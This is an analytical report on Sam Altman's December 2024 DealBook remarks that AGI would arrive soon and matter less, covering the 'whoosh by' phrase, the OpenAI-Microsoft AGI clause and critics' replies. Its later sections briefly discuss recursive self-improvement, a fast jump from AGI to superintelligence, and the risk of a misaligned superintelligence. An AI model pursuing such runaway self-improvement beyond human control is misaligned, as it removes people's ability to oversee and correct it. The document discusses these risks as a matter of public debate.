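# Sam Altman's December 2024 DealBook Summit remarks on AGI and the phrase "whoosh by"

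## The interview and its setting

On Wednesday 4 December 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in New York that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive sooner than most people think and matter much less. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. Andrew Ross Sorkin, the founder of DealBook, the business news arm of The New York Times, was interviewing him at the annual DealBook Summit. The prediction carried weight partly because OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also mattered because, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest investor, the arrival of AGI could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most advanced technology. Press reports trace the phrase "whoosh by", which often appears in accounts of the interview, to a podcast from a month earlier.

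Sorkin and Altman spoke in front of a live audience at Jazz at Lincoln Center, according to the episode notes for *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), The New York Times' podcast of the interview. The 36-minute podcast was released on 5 December. There is also a video, and the newspaper published a condensed excerpt later in December, so quotations from the excerpt may not match the recording word for word. Altman was one of several technology leaders on the programme. Marketing AI Institute's *AI's Top Leaders Share Bold Visions at This Year's DealBook Summit* also covered the sessions with Sundar Pichai of Google and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon.

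At the time of the interview, the host's newspaper, The New York Times, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had infringed copyright in its news articles. Both companies denied the claims. The newspaper disclosed the suit in its introduction to the excerpt, which Telecom Live's *Sam Altman downplays the dangers of AI* reprinted.

### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in a copy of the charter from March 2019. Under this definition, a system qualifies if it does most paid work better than people do, regardless of how it does the work and even if it cannot do some jobs.

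The New York Times podcast notes define AGI more loosely, as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". This definition is harder to meet than the charter's because it allows no exceptions and includes abilities that nobody pays for. Someone with it in mind would find it much stranger to hear that AGI will not matter much than someone who had just read the charter.

OpenAI also had no public yardstick for how close it was to AGI. In July 2024 it gave its staff a five-level scale of progress: conversational chatbots (level 1), human-level problem solving (level 2), agents (level 3), AI that aids invention (level 4) and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation (level 5). Executives reportedly put the company at level 1, about to reach level 2. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the scale did not mention AGI, which could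 therefore belong at level 4, level 5 or beyond.

Superintelligence, the larger step, means AI far more capable than the best humans. Goldman described OpenAI's idea of it as a system more intelligent than all humans put together. In a September 2024 post on his personal website, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen, which gives a range from early 2030 to the middle of 2038. Altman also wrote in the post that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think", so he was already pairing fast technical progress with slow social change before his interview with Sorkin.

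### The AGI clause in December 2024

Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, the business of supplying its computing power, and an effective veto over major corporate decisions. Its access to the technology ran through 2030, The Information reported, and the only risk to that access was that OpenAI's board might decide the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this term when they negotiated the first deal in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

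Accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Microsoft's access "would be revoked", which suggests a total loss. Goldman quoted OpenAI's narrower description of its structure, which said that an AGI system "is excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" and that those terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology". Read literally, that would have left Microsoft with the models it already had but without access to the AGI system. GeekWire also described the loss as one of future models. That would still have seriously hurt Microsoft, which was building its products on each new OpenAI release.

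The decision lay with OpenAI's board, which included Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 2019 contract, by then a trial exhibit, defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. Willison objected that a contract that depends on when AGI arrives needs a more concrete definition.

In 2023, the two companies added a more concrete term, "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if the board found that OpenAI's AI was capable of generating the maximum profits due to its investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the AI did not have to earn the money first, but Microsoft had to approve the method for judging whether it could. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, have met the test while losing billions of dollars a year.

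How the new test related to the old one is less clear. The Decoder described the new test as an addition to the 2019 clause. According to The Information's December 2024 report, which Willison quoted, AGI would count as achieved "only" when OpenAI's systems could generate those profits. The difference affects how much power Altman's board had. The directors could have declared AGI on their own reading of one sentence if the 2019 test still stood by itself, but they needed Microsoft's agreement on the method if the profit test governed.

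The clause began as a safeguard against a single large company controlling AGI. By October 2024, OpenAI's executives saw it as a route to a better contract, according to a New York Times report summarised in Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*. But in the week of the summit, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering dropping the clause because it could put off investors whose money the company needed. Data Center Dynamics, relaying that report, noted that OpenAI wanted data centres that could cost $100 billion or more. The companies later rewrote the clause and then abandoned it, but on 4 December it was in force and both sides were bargaining over it.

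### The conversation, topic by topic

Video Highlight's *The Next Frontier*, a machine-made outline of the video, lists the topics in order, and reporters' quotations supply much of the remaining detail. Sorkin began with the launch of ChatGPT two years earlier. Altman recalled that OpenAI had decided to build an easier product after seeing developers hold conversations with GPT-3, one of its earlier language models.

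The "few thousand days" estimate came up next, and Altman stressed how uncertain it was. He was more definite about 2025, which he expected to be the year of agents, AI systems that can take on a complicated task, work on it with a range of tools, and come back with something of value. "That's the kind of thing I'd expect next year," he said, as Keegan reported the same day in *Sam Altman denies OpenAI’s Microsoft deal is falling apart, teases product launches*. On the scale OpenAI had shown its staff in July, agents were level 3.

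Sorkin then asked about reports that AI progress had hit a wall. Much of the recent progress had come from scaling, the practice of training models with more computing power and more data, and some people thought the gains from it were running out. Altman rejected the idea and said, in effect, that people should look at the curve of progress before betting against it. He also announced "12 Days of OpenAI", a launch or demonstration on each of the next twelve weekdays, starting the following morning.

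The interview then turned to the more technical question of what goes into a better model. Altman named compute, data and algorithms. He explained that a developer can trade one for another, since better data reduces the compute a model needs and extra compute can produce synthetic data (training material written by an AI system). According to Video Highlight, recent gains had come more from algorithms, but Altman wanted to improve all three at once.

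The conversation moved from computing power to Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's. The partnership had been under visible strain for months. In October, *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024) had reported that Microsoft grew wary of investing more after OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023. It also reported that OpenAI, which expected to lose $5 billion in 2024, had spent the past year trying to renegotiate for more computing power. Altman conceded on stage that there were "misalignments or challenges" but said, "I don't think we're disentangling." He saw no need for OpenAI to become good at building huge data centres itself. Part of the friction came from growth. ChatGPT had more than 300 million weekly users, a number that *OpenAI's Altman* (McKay, 2024) linked to the shortage of computing power.

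AGI came up at this point in the conversation through the contract. In Video Highlight's outline, the topic opens with the tension between the companies and what would happen to their deal if OpenAI achieved AGI. Altman's prediction that AGI would come soon and matter less than people expect comes directly after. An automatic summary is poor evidence for anyone's exact words, but it can get the order of topics right, and another of Altman's remarks that day fits that order. Data Center Dynamics quoted him as saying that OpenAI intended to treat AGI as "a mile marker along the way" and had "left ourselves some flexibility because we don't know what will happen". Flexibility about when AGI has arrived is odd in a forecast about technology, but it makes more sense from someone whose board can declare AGI and whose partner would lose by the declaration. The prediction was therefore at least partly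 an answer to a commercial question, though people have mostly repeated it without that context.

The conversation then turned to jobs and safety. Altman expected job disruption to start slowly and then intensify. On safety, he trusted researchers to solve the technical problems and governments to coordinate. He also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing its systems step by step, so that society has time to adapt while the stakes are lower.

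A good part of the rest of the interview was about Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, had since started a rival company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. Altman called xAI a "really serious competitor" and praised how quickly it had built Colossus, a computing cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Musk was by then close to Donald Trump, the president-elect, and Sorkin asked whether he might use that influence against competitors. Altman thought he would not, and said that doing so would be "profoundly un-American". Keegan quoted this remark, as did Morrow in *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*. Altman spoke with some sadness about the friendship and said he had grown up seeing Musk as a "mega-hero". He also answered a complaint that OpenAI was keeping investors away from its rivals, saying that investors were free to back a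 competitor but might lose the right to see OpenAI's confidential information.

The next subject was OpenAI's structure. The founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary with capped investor returns in 2019, when research began to cost more than donations could cover. Altman said they had not foreseen becoming a product company or needing so much capital, and that if they had, "we would have picked a different structure", as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. One option was a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh its mission and the public interest alongside profit, but he insisted that nothing was settled. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that change took effect in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control and holding 26% of the shares.

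Sorkin also asked why Altman owned no equity in the company he ran. Altman agreed that it was weird. He told the audience that if he had the chance again, he would take a little "just to never have to answer this question".

Late in the interview, the conversation turned to the lawsuits over training data, including the host newspaper's. Altman said AI should have a "right to learn" from published work, much as people do, but he wanted new ways to pay the people who make it. McKay reported that he suggested making micro-payments each time a system draws on someone's work and letting creators opt in to the use of their name and likeness.

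The last topic was fatherhood. Altman was expecting a child, and he told Sorkin that he was excited about AGI but that the prospect of becoming a parent meant more to him.

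## What Altman said, and where "whoosh by" comes from

### The AGI passage

Altman's prediction about AGI was the second half of a sentence about keeping OpenAI's options open. Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* prints the passage unbroken, with the remarks about a milestone and "flexibility" leading straight into "but my guess is". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* also keeps the "But". Other outlets dropped that word and began at "My guess", which makes the line sound more like a prepared forecast than it was.

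Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less", as quoted in Heath's report for The Verge, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. He then said that many of the safety fears that OpenAI and others had voiced "actually don't come at the AGI moment". After someone builds AGI, he said, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" and growth speeds up, and then there is "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we ...".

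Altman also thought economic upheaval would come somewhat later than most forecasts predicted, because "there's a lot of inertia in society". In the first couple of years, "maybe not that much changes", he said. "And then maybe a lot changes." People quoting the passage can easily leave out that last sentence, but it matters because it shows that Altman was describing a delay.

### The printed versions compared

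Reporters quoted the remark differently. An early copy of The Verge's article in its feed has "it matter much less", which the later text corrects to "it will matter much less". Marketing AI Institute also has "will". Windows Central has "it won't matter much less", which reverses the meaning, implying that AGI would matter about as much as people expect.

The Windows Central version is almost certainly a mistake. It conflicts with Altman's next remark, that the world mostly goes on as before, and with the article's summary, which describes the impact as small. Video Highlight's outline, made from the video rather than press reports, also describes AGI's impact as less than people expect. The same quotation turns "mile marker" into "mile-maker", so the transcription was careless in at least one other place. Altman may have said "it'll", which is easy to miss on a recording and would explain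 both errors, but that is a guess.

Smaller differences affect the first half of the prediction. Brave New Coin's *Sam Altman Redefines AGI* leaves out "in the world". Harshit (2024), in *We'll hit AGI sooner,” says Sam Altman, CEO of Open AI*, has "much sooner", which makes the forecast bolder. The "much" seems to come from "much less", the only place it appears in the fuller quotations.

The wording of the sentence about the world going on is harder to establish. Beebom's version is "the world goes on mostly the same way", followed by "The economy moves faster", which is not in The Verge's quotation. Beebom credits The Verge as its source, but the extra remark suggests that its writer probably listened to the interview too. Beebom also keeps a filler phrase ("It's like") that an editor would normally remove. Its version may therefore be closer to what Altman said, and it makes him sound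 less dismissive of AGI's economic effects.

No full transcript of the interview seems to be public. The New York Times podcast page has only the recording, and the newspaper's excerpt is too condensed to confirm the exact wording. Press reports are enough to establish that Altman said "it will matter much less", but the exact words of his next sentence need to be checked against the recording.

### Four claims in one passage

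Altman combined four claims, each of which could turn out true or false independently of the others: that AGI will arrive early, that its first effects will be small, that the main dangers will come later, and that superintelligence is a long way beyond AGI.

Altman gave no date for AGI in the passage. "Sooner than most people in the world think" compares his forecast with public opinion, and since most people have no firm expectation about AGI, the claim is hard to prove wrong. The dates in the coverage come largely from other occasions. Heath noted that Altman had recently hinted that AGI could arrive as soon as 2025 on existing hardware, while McKay summarised the DealBook forecast as "within a few years". It is also unclear who "we" refers to in "we will hit AGI". Harshit took the line as a timeline for OpenAI's own system, but Altman could have meant the whole field.

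Altman's claim about small effects is also relative to expectations. AGI could matter less than people think and still matter a great deal. This claim and his remark about inertia apply to roughly the first couple of years. The claim also leaves room for economic growth. Marketing AI Institute understood Altman to mean that AGI would bring massive economic progress while people moved on with their lives. On that reading, he was predicting that daily life would stay recognisable, which someone could accept while still expecting AGI to make a lot of money.

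Altman said that "a lot of the safety concerns" would not come at the moment of AGI, which implies that some would. Windows Central dropped this qualification, writing that the AGI moment "won't feature the safety concerns expressed". Altman's claim bears on when governments should step in. In an October 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published as *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he favoured careful safety testing only for "extremely superhuman" models. But he also expected "some really bad stuff to happen" before such models arrived, as it had with earlier technologies.

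Altman also didn't say how long the "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence would last. His "few thousand days" to superintelligence would end between early 2030 and the middle of 2038. If AGI arrived at the end of 2029, the continuation could last a few months or more than eight years. The claim about danger depends heavily on which it is. If superintelligence follows within months, its dangers arrive at almost the same time as AGI, and a society that needs a couple of years to react will not have enough time.

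Altman himself had pointed to something that could shorten the gap: AI doing the research that produces better AI. At DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers, in October 2024, he said that a system better at AI research than the whole of OpenAI would feel like "some sort of important discontinuity". He immediately added that it was probably still wrong to think of it that way and that progress would stay on a smooth exponential curve. A year later he told a16z that current technology might go far enough to "figure out the next breakthrough". This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to doubt that the continuation will be long.

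### Inertia and the Turing test

The best argument that AGI's first effects would be small is that societies adopt new technology much more slowly than laboratories build it. A company that could give a job to an AI system still has to find out that it can, decide to trust the system and reorganize the work around it. AGI could therefore exist, even by the demanding definition in OpenAI's charter, while work in most offices stayed the same.

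Altman said in the a16z interview that most people still think about what ChatGPT can do. Programmers in Silicon Valley who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, believe those people have no idea what is going on, he said, and a few scientists believe the same about the programmers. He called the gap between what models can do and what people do with them an "overhang" and said it was immense. If he is right, the best model's abilities are a poor guide to how most work gets done.

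But inertia may slow AGI less than it slowed earlier inventions. People had to redesign factories to make good use of electric motors, whereas a system that outperforms people at most paid work could presumably do much of the adoption work itself, such as rewriting old software or teaching staff. Legal, political and personal resistance would remain, but the delay might be much shorter than in the past.

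Altman's other argument is an analogy with the Turing test. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. For decades many people treated the test as a landmark for AI. Altman said on the 20VC podcast in November 2024 that people asked five years earlier would have said computers were not about to pass it. Computers then passed it, roughly speaking, and by his account society did not change much. He told a16z that "the world freaked out for like a week, two weeks" and then everything went on. He argues that the same will happen with AGI.

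The analogy shows that people are bad at predicting their own reactions to a milestone. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of AGI, because it relies on only one past milestone, and that milestone tested a different ability. A machine passes the Turing test by holding a convincing conversation, which few employers pay for on its own. The charter defines AGI by its ability to do most of the work that employers pay for.

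Altman's own views on science weaken the analogy further. At DevDay he called the ability to speed up scientific discovery "a very important part of having an AGI". He told a16z that AI doing science was his personal equivalent of the Turing test and "a real change to the world". These remarks imply that AGI, as he understands it, will matter a lot. They fit the DealBook prediction only if the discoveries take years to reach ordinary life. Such a delay is plausible for a new drug, which needs trials, but less so for a better algorithm. The case for small effects therefore depends mostly on inertia, and the Turing test serves as an illustration.

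By October 2025 Altman was also giving a different reason for calm. He told a16z that people and societies are "so much more adaptable than we think". This is close to the opposite of inertia, which delays disruption because society is slow to use the technology. An adaptable society may change quickly but get used to it, in which case AGI could matter enormously without people feeling that it had.

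### From the Turing test to AGI: the history of the phrase

Altman expressed the idea well before he used the phrase "whoosh by". In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he predicted that AGI would change the world, and jobs, much less than people thought. He sounded less relaxed at Stanford that spring. According to the summary in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he was asked whether the biggest danger from AGI was a cataclysm or something subtler. He said he was concerned about the subtle dangers because people are more likely to overlook them. One of his worries was whether society could adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes. The word "whoosh" does not appear in that summary.

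The earliest "whoosh" found for this report is from DevDay, at the start of October 2024. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, asked Altman how his views had evolved now that AGI no longer seemed likely to arrive overnight. Altman replied that people looking back would probably not agree on when AGI had arrived. He said that even the Turing test, which he had always considered a clear milestone, went through a fuzzy period and then "went whoosh and bye, no one cared". That wording comes from a machine transcript of the podcast Latent Space, which used poor audio from public sources, and Altman presumably said "whooshing by" or something close to it. Willison, who wrote about the event, noted that OpenAI did not invite the media or livestream it, which may be why press accounts start the story a month later.

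They trace it to 20VC, a podcast hosted by the investor Harry Stebbings. 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024) dates the episode to 4 November. Stebbings interviewed Altman at an OpenAI developer event, and near the end they discussed the next five years. Altman imagined a crazy pace of discovery, with people looking back and saying, "man, the AGI moment came and went", while society itself changed "surprisingly little". Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024), a timestamped summary, next lists the Turing test as his example, followed by his qualification that society will change significantly in the long term.

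It is less certain that Altman used "whooshing" on 20VC. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* puts the phrase in quotation marks in its headline, but the article uses "whooshing by" outside the quotations, to describe the Turing test. Ijaz's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman Predicts AGI Could Appear Within Five Years* quotes "came and went" and "surprisingly little" from the same interview but does not include "whoosh". Altman had used the word about the Turing test a month before, so he probably used it again. The headline then applied it to AGI instead.

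Altman spoke at DealBook a month later. None of the press quotations from the stage contains "whoosh", and neither does Video Highlight's outline, although an outline could easily miss a single word. The phrase seems to have become associated with DealBook through Windows Central's write-up. The summary at the top of that article combines, in one sentence, Altman's DealBook claim that the AGI moment will not bring the safety concerns and his 20VC claim that it will have "surprisingly little" societal impact. A reader who stopped there would have thought that "surprisingly little" came from the DealBook stage, though further down the article introduces "whoosh by" as something Altman had "previously indicated".

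The same reporter, Kevin Okemwa, merged the remarks again in October 2025, in Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*. The article places the DealBook remark about safety directly before a prediction that AGI will come within five years and "whoosh by with surprisingly little societal impact", without indicating that the two came from different interviews.

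By then Altman had used the phrase in its popular sense himself. Erik Torenberg of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) asked him whether people should be less convinced that AGI was near, after GPT-5 had disappointed some of them. "AGI will come. It'll go whooshing by," Altman answered, adding that the world would not change as much as one would think it should. This remark, some ten months after DealBook, is the first clear case in the sources traced here of Altman using the phrase about AGI. Windows Central also credited him with saying "It won't actually be the singularity", a reference to the point at which progress runs away beyond human control. But in a16z's transcript, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz finishes Altman's sentence with those words, and Altman agrees.

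In December 2025 Altman used the phrase in the past tense. On the Big Technology Podcast he proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He said AGI had not changed the world that much, though it would in the long term. He also regretted that "we never defined that", even though OpenAI's charter had contained a definition since 2018. He wanted to be more careful with superintelligence, and the test he suggested was whether a system could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory.

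## How the press and critics read the remarks

### The headlines

Reporters emphasized different parts of the interview, and some of their headlines seem to contradict each other. Heath wrote in his headline for The Verge that Altman "lowers the bar for AGI". Variety's headline had Altman saying that the arrival of superintelligence would be "more intense than people think". Telecom Live reprinted the New York Times excerpt under the heading "Sam Altman downplays the dangers of AI", whereas The New York Times gave its podcast of the same conversation a neutral title.

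Heath based his story on the AGI passage. He quoted Altman's prediction, his remark about safety and his point about inertia, including "And then maybe a lot changes". Nothing in the headline reflects that last line.

Variety reporter Spangler (2024) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Arrival of AI 'Superintelligence'* that Altman expected minimal effects at first and intense ones eventually. But he also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although Altman's argument depends on the distinction between them. Spangler placed the "more intense" remark next to a point about job losses, and according to an aggregator's summary of Deadline's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns Of Rapid Disruption From "Superintelligence"* (2024), Altman said that AI's economic impact might be slower but more intense than people anticipate. Altman was therefore probably talking about the economy, and the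 headline writers applied his remark to superintelligence instead. Deadline's headline also replaced "slower" with "rapid".

Variety also seems to have introduced a date for AGI, though Altman had given none. Vandavasi's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says The Reach of AI ‘Superintelligence’*, a clumsily reworded copy of the Variety article, describes the agents that Altman expected in 2025 as the first examples of AGI.

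Some newsrooms found other topics more newsworthy. The Associated Press's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says it would be ‘profoundly un-American’* (2024), which Fortune published that afternoon, led with Elon Musk.

### Did OpenAI redefine AGI?

Heath mainly objected that OpenAI's leaders had started using "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI. His colleagues took the same view in The Verge's podcast episode *AGI is coming and nobody cares* (2024), which discussed an "about-face" by Altman and an industry that changes its targets. Beebom called the remarks a flip-flop and contrasted them with Altman's May 2023 US Senate testimony, in which he urged lawmakers to regulate AI.

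The best evidence for the charge is OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company wrote that such systems could turbocharge the global economy and give everyone help with almost any cognitive task. It also warned of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" and promised to operate as if the risks were existential. A reader who took the essay seriously would have been surprised to hear Altman say, less than two years later, that AGI would matter much less than people think.

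In March 2025, OpenAI gave its own account of the change in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which does not mention Heath or the DealBook interview. The company wrote that it "used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment", when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw AGI's arrival as "just one point along a series" of increasingly useful systems. On this account, OpenAI had changed its mind about how progress happens. If each system is only somewhat better than the last, the first to meet the definition of AGI will not make a dramatic difference by itself.

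But OpenAI had already described something very close to Altman's "long continuation" in 2023. "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence," it wrote in the earlier essay, adding that progress would probably continue from there, possibly at the pace of the past decade for a long time. So Altman did not invent the idea for the DealBook audience, although the charge of an about-face implies that he did. The March 2025 statement is also a poor guide to what OpenAI believed in 2023. The older view it describes may date from 2019, since its example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse.

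In 2023 OpenAI used "AGI" for everything from the first such system to a "misaligned superintelligent AGI". At DealBook Altman used it only for the beginning of that range. Heath was right that much of what OpenAI had promised and feared from AGI now went by another name, but the two-stage picture predated the remarks, and the charter's definition stayed the same.

The March 2025 statement is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AGI will matter little. OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI would probably differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a reply that one author wrote in a personal capacity. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* points out that forecasters call progress continuous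 when it follows the existing trend, and that a trend can be predictable without being slow or safe. It accuses OpenAI of "doublespeak" for presenting the transition as gradual and manageable while also expecting it to transform the world in a few years.

This criticism goes slightly too far, because OpenAI said the transformation would start in a few years but didn't say when it would end. At DealBook, Altman described a delay and then perhaps large changes, which is at least consistent, though it makes AGI important in the long run.

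### The Microsoft contract as a motive

Heath also suggested why OpenAI might prefer a modest definition of AGI. Its contract with Microsoft had what amounted to "an escape hatch", triggered by AGI rather than superintelligence, so a lower bar for AGI would let OpenAI get out of the contract sooner. Heath added that The Verge had heard of a plan to combine OpenAI's large language models and declare the result to be AGI.

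Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also feared a premature declaration of AGI. OODA Loop, summarising another press report, wrote that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.

The $100 billion profit test makes it less plausible that OpenAI could get out of its contract with Microsoft just by talking AGI down. By the account published later that December, OpenAI needed a system capable of producing that much profit. Microsoft also had to approve the method of judging the system's earning power. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, though losses did not rule out a declaration of AGI. The Decoder also relayed a source's claim that Microsoft would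 get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that was true, a declaration would have gained OpenAI very little before then, although other reports of the contract said that Microsoft would lose access.

The report that OpenAI might drop the clause, two days after the interview, fits the escape theory even less well, because a company planning to use the clause to escape would not usually offer to remove it. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI seeks to unlock investment by ditching ‘AGI’ clause with Microsoft*, the change would let Microsoft keep investing in the company and using its technology after AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI aims to attract more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) spread the story more widely.

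OpenAI might, however, seek concessions from Microsoft in return for dropping the AGI clause. The more likely AGI seemed to arrive soon, the more Microsoft should have been willing to concede. The Financial Times described the clause as a protection against commercial misuse of a powerful technology, and such a protection is easier to drop if AGI is only a "mile marker". Both motives fit the evidence better than a wish to escape the Microsoft deal, but nobody has shown that either shaped Altman's remarks.

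OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement on 28 October 2025. It required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). A verified declaration would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. OpenAI could therefore still gain from an early AGI, but it could no longer decide the matter alone or cut Microsoft off from its best models.

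The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had published no criteria for the new arrangement's panel and had not said who would sit on it. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Nadella had dismissed claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". OpenAI had also described AGI as one point in a series, but its contract still needed a single date for reaching it.

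That need ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that its own licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. The Verge and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

Altman's conduct is the best evidence against a purely commercial explanation. He was already playing down AGI in January 2024, months before the reports that OpenAI's executives saw the clause as a way to get a better contract. In December 2025, when a declaration still had financial consequences, he suggested on a podcast that AGI had already gone by. Yet in a joint statement the following February, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. If Altman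 had wanted to trigger the clause, that was the time to try. The contract may have made his view convenient, but he held it both before and after it was most useful.

Beebom suggested that Musk's lawsuit may also have motivated Altman's remarks. The suit claimed that OpenAI's control of AGI without adequate safeguards could be catastrophic. Altman had an interest in calming that fear, but Beebom gave no evidence that the lawsuit affected his answer.

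### The exchange about safety

Sorkin asked Altman whether he had any faith that "the government, or somebody" would work out how to avoid the existential threats posed by superintelligent AI. Altman said that the smartest people in the world would work on a set of technical problems and that he assumed they would solve them, though he admitted to being "a little bit too optimistic by nature". He started to call deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, "magic", then corrected himself and called it an "incredible piece of science" that could itself help with very hard problems.

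Altman said that even if researchers made superintelligence technically safe, there would have to be "global coordination" between governments. He assumed that people would "rise to the occasion", but admitted that it looked challenging.

In her analysis for CNN, Morrow wrote, "That's a lot of assuming." She compared Altman's confidence in deep learning to trusting ExxonMobil to solve the climate crisis, and wanted him and other AI boosters to explain exactly what they mean by "we'll figure it out". She noted that researchers admit they do not understand precisely how AI systems work, and that governments coordinate slowly and often not at all. She found the industry's leaders "shockingly blasé" about the lack of regulation.

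Altman's forecast strengthens her criticism because he expected AGI sooner than most people do, which leaves governments less time for the coordination he himself called challenging. He also hoped that AI would help make AI safe, but the MIRI reply argues that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably tries to solve the safety problem, and that a system capable of solving it might also be capable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledged in its March 2025 statement that using greater intelligence to align superintelligence (that is, to make it act as people intend) is "not yet proven".

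Altman gave a more practical answer elsewhere in the interview. When Sorkin brought up critics who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety, he replied, "I'd point to our track record," as Spangler reported. Altman argued that people now generally accept ChatGPT as reasonably safe and robust, and that OpenAI had made it so by releasing its systems and improving them. "We need to start while the stakes are lower," he said, in McKay's report.

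OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one, while the public and lawmakers get used to the technology. A laboratory that worked in secret until it had built something very powerful might have only one chance to get it right. Early release also reveals problems that nobody in a lab would think of.

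Iterative deployment depends on each system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported it for the models of early 2025, but thought it worthwhile only if developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". He expects phase changes, points at which a new model is different enough that the old precautions fail. The same increase in ability might both break the safeguards and make their failure far more dangerous. If he is right, a good record with ChatGPT is only weak evidence that OpenAI can manage superintelligence.

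OpenAI had been more specific about stopping in its 2023 essay. It said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It called for independent audits before releases and public standards for when to stop a training run, and said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. Altman could have given Sorkin any of these answers, but the quotations from the stage include none of them, so Morrow's complaint holds for the interview.

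OpenAI and Altman later sounded less relaxed. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. At a summit in India in 2026, Altman compared the global oversight he wanted for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency's role in nuclear power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. That September, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

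### Would the continuation be long?

Altman's reassurance about safety depends on there being time between AGI and superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued that there might be very little. He reasoned that AI research would be one of the first jobs an AGI could do. A leading laboratory had a few hundred people working on better algorithms. Once AI could do that work, the laboratory could run millions of copies of it, day and night and eventually faster than any person thinks. Aschenbrenner estimated that these copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, enough to get from AGI to superintelligence.

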